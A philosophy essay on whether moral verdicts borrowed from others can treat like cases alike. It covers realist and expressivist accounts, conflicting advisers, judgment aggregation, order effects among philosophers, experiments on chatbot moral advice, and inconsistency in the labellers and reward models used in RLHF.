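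A realist can also reply that "suspicious" might mean either that the evidence is poor or that relying on it is objectionable for some other reason. Realism implies at most that Sofia's word can be good evidence. Reading a friend's diary is a reliable way to learn her secrets, but that doesn't make it acceptable. If moral deference is suspicious because the person who defers lacks moral understanding or independence, the fault is not in the evidence, and the second premise is false. This reply seems the most promising, although it doesn't easily explain why Andow's participants doubted whether a friend's word provides moral knowledge.

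McGrath also excludes cases in which someone defers because his own judgment may be impaired. Davia and Palmira give the example of a teacher who fears that his frustration with a disruptive student will make him grade a paper too harshly, so he asks a colleague what grade it deserves. His deference isn't suspicious. John may resemble this teacher, since he presumably wants to see the film and the homeless man would be harmed if John made a self-serving mistake. If John asks Sofia partly because she has nothing to gain from the answer, his deference isn't entirely pure.

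The puzzle also arises for some views that reject realism. Christine Korsgaard thinks that moral requirements follow from commitments every agent must have, rather than from facts independent of agents. On her view, moral questions still have the same answers for everyone, and some people could be better than others at working them out. Davia and Palmira conclude that the puzzle arises for any view on which the answers to moral questions don't depend on whom you ask, so rejecting realism helps only if one also rejects this kind of objectivity.

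### If moral judgments express attitudes

Expressivists think that people who call an act wrong are mainly expressing disapproval. Hare's related view, prescriptivism, is that moral judgments are prescriptions for how to act that apply to anyone in the same situation. Expressivists and prescriptivists both treat the supervenience requirement as a rule for keeping attitudes or prescriptions consistent, since they can't explain it by claiming that conflicting verdicts misdescribe the facts.

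According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare explains the supervenience requirement by the use of moral language to teach others our standards, which works only if they can recognise a pattern to follow. If a mother praised her son for sharing his lunch and scolded him the next day for doing exactly the same, he couldn't tell what she wanted. Simon Blackburn argues that attitudes that varied between matching situations would be poor guides to what to do. Allan Gibbard derives the requirement from the consistency that planning needs.

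Blackburn also uses supervenience against realists. Someone who understands the word "wrong" can conceive that a particular broken promise is wrong even though it makes people as happy as possible overall. She can also conceive that it isn't wrong, with all the natural facts unchanged. But she can't conceive of two such acts that are alike in every natural respect, only one of which is wrong. Blackburn asks why she can't combine the two possibilities if each makes sense separately. Realists think that "wrong" refers to a property, so they seem to need to explain this. Blackburn can say that judging the two acts differently would defeat the practical purpose of moral attitudes. Some realists reply that moral properties are natural properties as a matter of conceptual truth, even though people have to discover which ones.

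Critics such as Zangwill and Nicholas Sturgeon doubt that expressivists have the better explanation. Teaching and decision-making may require consistency across situations that people could face, but it is unclear why they would require it across every possible world. The usefulness of consistency also doesn't show that an inconsistent person misunderstands moral words.

Even if the expressivist explanations succeed, they require little of John. His attitudes are consistent if he tolerates his own trip and would tolerate any trip exactly like it. Hare's rationale comes closest to supporting the grasp demand, because John couldn't teach anyone the standard behind Sofia's verdict. But Sofia may be able to teach it to him, and people learning a standard often have to accept verdicts before they see the pattern.

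### Approving on someone's word

It is less clear whether John can get an attitude from Sofia in the first place. Fletcher argues that moral deference seems odd because moral judgments are connected to desire-like attitudes. He notes that pure, direct moral deference is extremely rare, and doubts that enough people worry about losing moral understanding to explain this. In his view, moral sentiments are responses to the properties of an act or a person. Someone who hears only that a colleague's cousin did something immoral knows too little about those properties to respond to them. That person judges that disapproval would be fitting but probably doesn't feel any. Fletcher uses the same account to explain why deferring about beauty or about what is good for a person seems odd.

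David Enoch's explanation is similar. Someone who learns from testimony that a war is wrong seems cold if she feels nothing about it, but it also seems odd for her to become indignant about its wrongness without knowing what makes it wrong.

These explanations fit the cousin better than they fit John. John knows about the money and the homeless man, so he has plenty to respond to emotionally, but his feelings still haven't settled the question. Sofia also told him he may go, and accepting this might require only that he not disapprove of going. Fletcher's explanation would apply more clearly if Sofia had told him the trip was wrong and he had believed her without feeling reluctant to go.

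Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that another person's word can give someone strong reasons to approve or disapprove. He uses "approve" for a simple feeling that requires less than appreciating an artwork or blaming someone. To isolate the effect of moral testimony, he compares cases that differ as little as possible. In each of them, the hearer disapproves of an act he knows nothing else about:

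- Wei, who is highly reliable, reports that someone did something wrong.
- Xiao, who is just as reliable, reports only that someone did something.
- Ying, who is only fairly reliable, reports that someone did something wrong.
- Zhao, who is extremely reliable, reports that someone did something evil and monstrous.

Wodak thinks the hearer clearly has less reason to disapprove on Xiao's or Ying's word than on Wei's, and more reason on Zhao's. If so, Wei's testimony must provide some reason to disapprove. He finds the same pattern with beliefs, such as the belief that publishing people's identifying details online is immoral, and with actions. In his example, a spy pushes a stiff button only because a reliable informant has left a message that morality requires it. Wodak thinks the spy acts for a moral reason and deserves praise, although the message doesn't make the action right.

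An opponent might object that this method finds reasons where there are none, since someone who hears that a friend told a hilarious joke has no reason to laugh unless he hears the joke. Wodak agrees about the joke but says that the method doesn't imply otherwise, because someone who hears that the joke was hilarious seems to have no more reason to laugh than someone who hears only that the friend said something. Much then depends on whether disapproval is like amusement. It might be more like fear, since a neighbour's warning can make it reasonable to fear a dog one has never seen.

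Another problem is that the word "wrong" can convey non-moral information. The hearer may guess from Wei's report that somebody was hurt or cheated, and disapprove of that. Wodak stipulates that the hearer makes no such inference, but readers may find the inference hard to set aside. John's case avoids the problem because he already has the relevant facts. If Sofia had told him that the trip was wrong, he would still seem to have more reason to disapprove of going than if she had said nothing, or if a friend with a poor record had told him the same.

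Wodak points out that his conclusion makes it harder to explain why moral deference is odd. Fletcher and Enoch say it is odd to take a moral belief from someone else because it is odd to take the accompanying feeling from them. But if testimony provides good reasons for the feeling, it is unclear why having it should be odd. Fletcher could answer that good reasons for a feeling don't always produce it. A patient may have good reason to be grateful to an anonymous blood donor and still find it hard to feel grateful. Wodak could then be right that testimony supports such feelings, even if Fletcher is right that it doesn't usually produce them.

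### Why expressivism doesn't settle the matter

An expressivist could accept either part of this answer and reach a different conclusion about John. If Sofia's word doesn't change his attitudes, he may repeat her verdict without making a moral judgment of his own, in which case he would have no judgment to be grounded or groundless. If it does change them, Wodak's argument suggests he can have a good reason for the change even if there are no moral facts. Whenever John and Sofia disagreed in the past, he eventually came to share her view, so her verdict is evidence of the attitude he would reach after thinking further.

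Realists can also accept that moral judgments and feelings usually go together, and Fletcher presents his explanation as compatible with realism. McGrath thinks emotivism, an early form of expressivism, fits easily with suspicion of moral deference. But an emotivist still has to explain why people sometimes seek moral advice and trust some advisers more than others.

Blackburn and Gibbard, who no longer present themselves as opponents of moral truth, defend quasi-realism. This view starts from attitudes but aims to justify talking about moral truth and objectivity as realists do. If it succeeds, they can say that Sofia knows more about morality than John does, and they then face McGrath's puzzle too.

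Applied to John, the three views compare as follows:

| View | Source of the supervenience requirement | Status of the borrowed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalism | Moral properties are natural properties, so matching cases can't differ morally | Grounded in the same way as a belief based on a weather forecast, unless Vogelmann's argument succeeds |
| Non-naturalist realism | Moral laws, or some other necessary connection, tie moral facts to non-moral ones | Grounded if Sofia is reliable, although the oddness of deference still needs explaining |
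| Expressivism and prescriptivism | Attitudes must be consistent if they are to guide decisions or teach standards | Depends on whether John comes to share Sofia's attitude and whether her word gives him a reason to |

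## Can someone who relies on several advisers, or an erratic one, still treat like cases alike?

Naturalists, non-naturalist realists and expressivists all expect John to judge like cases alike. He can hardly fail while he has only one verdict from Sofia. But if he regularly asks for moral advice, he will accept many verdicts on testimony, and some may conflict.

### One consistent adviser

Suppose Sofia is perfectly consistent, so that her verdict on any case depends only on its non-moral features. If John always asks her and believes her, his verdicts depend only on those features too. He treats like cases alike without knowing why any verdict is correct, just as a child who copies from a multiplication table always gives the same answer to 7 × 8.

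This works only if John describes each case fully. If he forgets to mention that he promised the money to the homeless man, Sofia will judge a different case from the one he faces. She may also notice a difference that he misses, and then he will have different verdicts on two cases that look identical to him. He can still respect supervenience by inferring that the cases differ somehow, which is reasonable if he has good reason to think Sofia is consistent.

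Consistency doesn't make her right, of course. If she wrongly thinks that promises never matter, John will make the same mistake every time.

### Two advisers who disagree

John also has a friend called Omar, who is as consistent as Sofia but disagrees with her about 30% of kinds of case. John phones whichever of them happens to be free, so each question is equally likely to go to either. Two identical cases get different verdicts only if the case is of a disputed kind and the two questions go to different people:

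0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

So John contradicts himself on 15% of such pairs, although neither of his advisers ever does. A contradiction becomes more likely as the number of cases grows. If he asks about five identical cases of a disputed kind, the chance that all five questions go to the same adviser is only 1 in 16.

John can avoid this by choosing his adviser according to the case. If he takes every question about money to Sofia and every question about family to Omar, and has a fixed rule for questions about both, identical cases always go to the same person. His verdicts again depend only on the features of the case. The trouble comes from letting something irrelevant, such as who is free that evening, decide whose verdict he gets.

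### A reliable adviser who makes random mistakes

Now suppose John asks only Sofia, who is right 90% of the time, but her mistakes are random and independent of one another. She might be tired one day and distracted the next. If he asks her about two identical cases, her answers differ when she gets exactly one of them wrong:

(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18

An adviser who is right 90% of the time still gives conflicting verdicts on 18% of identical pairs. For an adviser who is right with probability r, the figure is 2r(1 − r), which falls to about 2% when r is 0.99 and peaks at 50% when r is 0.5.

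An adviser can also be consistent without being fully reliable. If all of Sofia's mistakes concerned promises, and she made the same mistake whenever a promise was involved, she could be right 90% of the time and never contradict herself. An adviser who was wrong about everything would also be perfectly consistent.

None of this gives John a reason to rely on himself instead. If he were right only six times out of ten, and his mistakes were also independent, his own verdicts would conflict on 48% of pairs of identical cases. He would therefore contradict himself less often by deferring to Sofia.

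### Three advisers and two questions

Asking several people and following the majority might seem safer. Suppose three advisers agree that an act of a certain sort is wrong if it was both harmful and avoidable, and only then. They disagree about whether a particular act was harmful and whether it was avoidable:

| | Harmful? | Avoidable? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
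| Second adviser | Yes | No | No |
| Third adviser | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each adviser reasons well, but if John follows the majority on every question, he will believe that the act was harmful and avoidable, that harmful and avoidable acts are wrong, and that the act wasn't wrong.

He will also treat like cases differently. Suppose all three advisers agree that a second act was harmful and avoidable, and therefore wrong. John then believes that both acts have the two features that settle whether an act is wrong, but he condemns only the second. Adopting the majority's verdicts alone would not cause this problem, since a majority of consistent advisers would always give the same verdict on an exact duplicate. The problem arises because John has adopted their reasons as well.

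Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. Three judges may vote in the same pattern as John's advisers, so that the court accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. The court can count only the votes on liability (a conclusion-driven procedure) and find the defendant not liable, or it can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them (a premise-driven procedure) and find him liable.

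List and Pettit show that the same thing can happen in any group whose members have views on connected questions. In one example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. A majority accepts each condition, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A premise-driven procedure would commit the group to a sacrifice that none of its members wants.

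In choosing a procedure, John also chooses what to defer on. He can accept the verdict of the majority of the three people, that the act wasn't wrong. Or he can take the majority's word that the act was harmful and avoidable, and conclude that it was wrong. Hardly anyone objects to relying on others for facts like these.

More sophisticated voting rules don't remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, which generalises List and Pettit's result. In John's case, it concerns any rule for combining his advisers' answers that meets four conditions:

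- The rule works for any combination of views, provided that each adviser is consistent and answers every question.
- The combined answers are also consistent and complete.
- The combined answer to each question depends only on the advisers' answers to that question.
- If all the advisers agree on an answer, the rule adopts it.

When the questions are connected in ways like those in the table, the only rule that meets all four conditions is to copy the same adviser on every question. Theorists call this rule a dictatorship, but here it would only mean that John always believes Sofia.

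John can avoid this difficulty by giving up one of the conditions. If he uses the premise-driven procedure, he gives up the third, because his answer about wrongness depends on his answers about harm and avoidability. He could also leave some questions open, for instance by accepting that the act was harmful while suspending judgment on whether it was avoidable and whether it was wrong. The difficulty is therefore a reason to choose a method carefully, but it doesn't prove that nobody can learn from more than one adviser.

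### People who judge for themselves

These clashes would count against moral testimony in particular only if people who judge for themselves were more consistent. There is good evidence that they often aren't. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) reports that the order in which people read moral scenarios affected their judgments, and that the effects were about as large among professional philosophers as in two comparison groups.

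Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up with a study designed to give philosophers every chance of doing better. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In the other, someone saves the five by either pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or dropping a person there through a trapdoor.

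Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Their average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 (slightly good) when they read that case first, but 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second, after the hiker or the trapdoor case. Order had much less effect on ratings of pushing the hiker, which averaged 5.5 when that case came first and 5.2 when it came second. These results fit the proposal in *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) that order affects only verdicts on acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable act comes immediately before.

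Order also affected whether people treated the two acts alike. When the switch came first, 24% rated pushing the hiker and flipping the switch as equally good or bad, but 45% did so when it came second. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who gave equal ratings to the two acts they read about rose from 26% to 56%. The rise was smaller among the other philosophers, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

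The consistency demand requires verdicts to depend only on the non-moral features of the acts. These verdicts also depended on which case was read first, which doesn't change what happens in either case.

The same study tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read equivalent options described by how many people would die. On the first such scenario they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the description was about deaths, compared with 32% when it was about people saved. For non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. Since participants were assigned a wording at random, the result suggests that at least 47 in every 100 philosophers would have chosen differently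 with the other wording.

One possible defence is that the two wordings describe different facts. David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and take a stated number of deaths as a minimum too. Anyone who reads the numbers this way believes the cases differ, so choosing differently doesn't violate the consistency demand. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario, but preferences there moved closer to an even split. They would also have expected a smaller effect among experts, who presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

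Reflection didn't reduce the effects either. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but order and wording affected them just as much. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these problems or had already held stable views about them. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

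These results make it hard to demand perfect consistency from testimony. If a verdict is groundless whenever its source might have given a different verdict on a matching case, then many verdicts that ethicists reach by themselves are groundless too. The results don't show how often people contradict themselves in ordinary life, however, because psychologists chose the scenarios for their tendency to produce such effects.

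A critic could answer that people who judge for themselves can at least notice a clash and correct it. This may be true; the experiment didn't test it, since nobody pointed out a clash to participants and asked them to reconsider. But John can also notice that two of his borrowed verdicts conflict, and he can be just as willing to give one up. Vogelmann excuses judges who overlook a match, provided they are willing to revise their verdicts, and John deserves the same allowance.

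Order effects also make human advisers less consistent than you would expect from their records. If John asks Sofia about the switch just after they discuss the hiker, she may answer differently than she would have the day before.

### When the adviser is a chatbot

In the first well-known experiment on moral advice from a chatbot, the adviser was obviously erratic. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They used several wordings and started a new conversation each time. They got arguments for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others.

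The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed one to each participant, who then judged either the switch case or a case of pushing a large stranger off a bridge. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The advice influenced verdicts in both cases, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. Its effect was almost the same whichever source the researchers named. Yet 80% of participants said they would have reached the same verdict without advice.

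The researchers recruited 1,851 people in the United States but analysed only the 767 who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice afterwards. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who remember advice well may also be more influenced by it. A later paper, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), supports the main finding. In its two studies, with 1,925 participants in total, advice from ChatGPT affected decisions about as much as expert advice did, though some decisions were less easily influenced, particularly those based on negative emotions.

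The ChatGPT of 2022 is long out of date, but later language models have also been inconsistent. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which language models gave different answers to logically equivalent versions of the same dilemma, while people's answers stayed relatively stable.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) investigated how AI moral advice persuades people, using everyday dilemmas instead of trolley cases. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants, all in the United Kingdom, answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

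In the first study, 189 participants judged six dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a human with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Believing the adviser was human made no significant difference to the answers, even though participants rated the human as more reliable and, when the advice was altruistic, as more trustworthy.

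The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. The 490 participants judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called "AdviceAI", then judged the dilemma again with its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless answers during the trial. It told one participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy at least three potted plants. Participants rated the quality of the bad version's advice 71 points lower than the other version's on a 100-point scale.

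The chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how much participants followed the final advice. The estimates imply that selfish advice moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the chatbot had previously been good or bad. Altruistic advice moved them the other way by about 6 points after the good version and 11 after the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. Ignoring direction, answers changed by 18.5 points on average.

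In the third study, 663 participants used the good version, which then recommended the selfish option with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The absurd advice warned that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The results were as follows:

- With no reasons, the recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option.
- With good reasons, it had no significantly greater effect. The published averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points.
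- With absurd reasons, it backfired and moved answers about 7 points towards the altruistic option. The researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough, without weighing either the adviser's record or the reasons. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report similar evidence in *Justification optional* (2026). The 1,269 participants in their experiment accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human. The researchers suggest that people may welcome advice as an easy way out of a dilemma.

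However, the third study does not fully establish that participants were deferring. The version without reasons still reminded them that the laptop would sell for $300 online, the obvious reason for selling it there. A blunt recommendation may have prompted some of them to think of that reason again and give it more weight. The study was also too small to rule out a modest advantage for good reasons.

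In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that participants were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed an AI had produced it, whether or not one had. This may be compatible with the experiments that found people treat human and AI judgments equally, because Garcia and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a judgment, not whether it changed their own verdict. Participants in the first study by Landes and colleagues trusted the human more than the AI but were equally persuaded by both.

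None of these experiments gave one person conflicting advice on two matching cases, so they don't measure how often chatbot users contradict themselves. But they suggest that users don't protect themselves well against an erratic adviser. If people ignore a chatbot's record and judge each answer separately, two plausible but contradictory answers may both influence them. The effect is limited because the advice moved most verdicts only part of the way. Even after selfish advice, whether it came with good reasons or none, participants in the third study leaned towards the altruistic option on average.

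### Repairing a clash

John can do better by comparing the answers he gets. Suppose Sofia is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, and she gives opposite answers on two cases that he believes are identical. One answer must be right and the other wrong, and he has no more reason to believe the first than the second, so his confidence in each should fall from 90% to 50%. If her answers had agreed, the chance that both were right would have risen to 0.81/0.82, or nearly 99%.

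Asking again can therefore help. The majority of three independent answers from Sofia would be right about 97% of the time. In practice her answers won't be independent, since she will remember what she said before and may repeat the same mistake. A chatbot can answer afresh in a new conversation, but its answers may agree only because it has a general bias towards one side. Krügel and colleagues suggest that users also ask it for arguments on the other side.

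When Sofia and Omar disagree, John can compare their records. If she is right about 90% of kinds of case and he is right about 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 30%. Sofia will be right in three-quarters of those disagreements. If John always followed her, he would be right 90% of the time and never contradict himself, but if he phoned whoever was free, he would be right only 82.5% of the time.

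Often the best remedy is for John to tell Sofia about the clash. She may point out a difference that he missed, such as a promise he had made in one case but not the other. Otherwise she should withdraw one of the verdicts, and John should also give up anything he inferred from it. If he inferred from her verdict on the cinema that he could go to a concert, he needs to reconsider the concert too.

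She could also help him see the answer for himself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* that AI advisers should do the same for their users, by questioning them instead of telling them what to do.

This wouldn't make John immune to the effects of order and wording, which influence even professional ethicists. But it would help him choose between verdicts when counting answers can't. If Sofia and Omar had equally good records and disagreed about his trip, he could restore consistency by picking either verdict and applying it to every matching case. To choose one for a better reason than a coin toss, he would need to know something about the trip that favours it.

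## Do verdicts learned from labellers and reward models treat like cases alike?

John has only two friends to ask, but a company that trains a chatbot on human feedback relies on many labellers, people it pays or asks to judge a model's outputs. Their choices help determine how the chatbot later answers questions like John's. These choices affect the chatbot through several stages of training, and each stage could lead it to treat like cases differently.

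### From comparisons to scores

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Labellers read a prompt with two possible responses and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, its score.
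3. The developer trains the chatbot to write responses that get high scores.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, though Christian and colleagues note that these methods capture equivalent preferences.

Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(a) is the score of response a, then:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

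Suppose a user asks whether he may go to the cinema or should feed a homeless man instead. Response a tells him he may go, and response b tells him to feed the man. If 60% of labellers prefer a, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% prefer a, they differ by about 2.2.

A 60/40 split can arise because six labellers in ten always prefer a and the other four always prefer b, or because every labeller wavers and chooses a 60% of the time. The formula gives the same gap in both cases, although each labeller is consistent only in the first.

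Training the chatbot can then turn a slight lead into near certainty. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the response's score and β sets how much the scores count. If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot will give response *a* 60% of the time, just as the labellers did. If β is 10, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it will give response *a* about 98% of the time. Its verdicts are then much more uniform than the labellers', and users can't tell that four labellers in ten disagreed.

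Similarly, the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in dilemmas about self-driving cars, larger models closely match people's combined preferences, but the models' preferences are almost deterministic where people's are more graded. Training on scores could partly explain the difference, although other causes are possible.

Reward modelling usually leaves out the labellers' reasons from the start. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants could add notes explaining their choices but didn't have to, and the Bradley-Terry formula couldn't use the notes anyway. If a majority of labellers accepted every reason for a verdict but rejected the verdict, as John's three advisers did, the comparisons wouldn't show it. Fitting a reward model is like trying to infer Sofia's standards from a long list of her verdicts, without her reasons.

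### What would count as treating like cases alike?

Once training ends, a reward model gives identical text identical scores. This meets the consistency demand only in the trivial way that John met it when he had a single verdict from Sofia. A chatbot may not meet it even in this way, because it usually generates its words partly at random.

A more useful test has two parts. The score or verdict should stay the same when only the wording, the order of the options or the names change, and it should change when a morally relevant fact does, such as whether John has promised the money to the homeless man. The consistency demand requires only the first part, which a model would pass even if it called every act wrong.

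The demand to treat like cases alike applied to cases that people believe to be alike. With models, it is simpler to compare the facts stated in the text, which avoids the question of whether models have beliefs.

### Do labellers repeat their own judgments?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked whether the same person rated similar items consistently in two public datasets that use a 100-point scale. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure described above.) They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 20% of 683 pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

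Similar items can still differ in ways that matter, so these figures overstate the problem. PluriHarms, whose labellers rated how harmful requests were, therefore used two kinds of pair. In three pairs, the requests had the same meaning in different words. Labellers' two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In four other pairs, one request was clearly more harmful, and labellers rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases.

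In the most extreme case, a labeller rated two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving one a harm rating of 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the labeller responded to the wording. But the request rated 0 asked how to maximise the reactor's power output, and the labeller may have taken it for an ordinary engineering question. If so, she believed the cases differed and did not violate the consistency demand. Either way, the developer's data contain opposite verdicts on what the researchers consider the same request.

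The same person can also rate identical text differently. One PRISM participant rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The researchers chose these examples for their inconsistency, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

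A small repeat test suggests that close judgments are the least stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their choices were so inconsistent on pairs where they had first called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers tested models only on pairs where they had called one "much better". The questions weren't specifically moral, but many moral comparisons are close too. The basic Bradley-Terry formula counts a slight preference as one win, the same as a strong one.

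Developers could leave out the least consistent labellers, but this might change the verdicts. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may arise simply because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, however carelessly she reads. Consistent labellers are therefore not necessarily better judges, and the researchers leave open whether removing the others would improve a reward model.

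### What happens when developers pool the labels?

Labellers who never contradict themselves may still disagree with one another about what a term means, as well as about values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own standard consistently, but their combined choices won't follow either one.

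Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse the general problem mathematically. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as who the labeller is or which instructions she received. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, trained on feedback from its mostly wealthy users. Most of these users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Poor and rich students who type the same question then get the same answer, although their incomes affect what they need to hear. The same problem arose when John forgot to tell Sofia about his promise.

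Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any scores.

Suppose there are three possible answers to John's question:

- A: You may go.
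- B: You may go, but give the man something as well.
- C: Stay at home and give him the money.

If 60% of labellers rank them A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the results are as follows:

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer B gets the highest score, although most labellers prefer A to either B or C. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But if labellers had compared only A and B, A would have scored higher. The order of A and B therefore depends on whether labellers also saw C, which has no bearing on what John may do. Earlier, his verdicts depended in a similar way on which friend was free that evening. Testing the finished reward model for consistency wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would rank A and B in the same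 order every time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that Borda counts also give labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) develops the comparison with voting. It treats preference training as an implicit election that inherits the known failures of the Borda count, including its tendency to pass over an option that would beat every other option head to head. It also repeats Dai and Fleisig's warning that the comparison is imperfect, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a vast range of responses and changes while developers are still collecting labels.

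As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one. When they tried this on data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for avoiding harm, their method detected the conflict between the two aims. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A developer can treat a wide range of scores as a sign that labellers disagreed, but it doesn't show why they did.

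### Do reward models keep their rankings when the wording changes?

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests this by altering the examples in RewardBench, a standard test. Each example pairs a better response with a worse one, and a reward model should give the better one the higher score. The researchers made 28 kinds of change that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing both, adding typos or putting extra quotation marks around the text.

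The changes made all ten of the leading reward models tested substantially less accurate, and some pushed accuracy below chance. Swapping the format of the final answers to mathematical problems could alone reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%. These figures understate how often rankings reversed. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, at least 10% of the rankings must have changed, but the total could be 20%, with 15% going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

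Some of the changes were strange, such as labelling every line of a correct computer program "bad". Another language model wrote the paraphrases, so a few may have altered the meaning. Most of the examples weren't about morality, although the safety examples come close because they test whether a reward model prefers a refusal to a dangerous answer.

Wu and colleagues also tried to train a more consistent reward model. They added a penalty, (r(y) − r(y′))², where y′ is a paraphrase of the response y. This comes close to writing the consistency demand into the training, because the penalty is zero only if both versions get the same score. They compared the result with a reward model trained in the standard way:

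| Examples | Training | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, altered wording |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Ordinary chat | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Safety | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy for both kinds of example. It also made the model more accurate on altered wording for ordinary chat, but on the safety examples the more consistent model was less accurate with either wording. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because their training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

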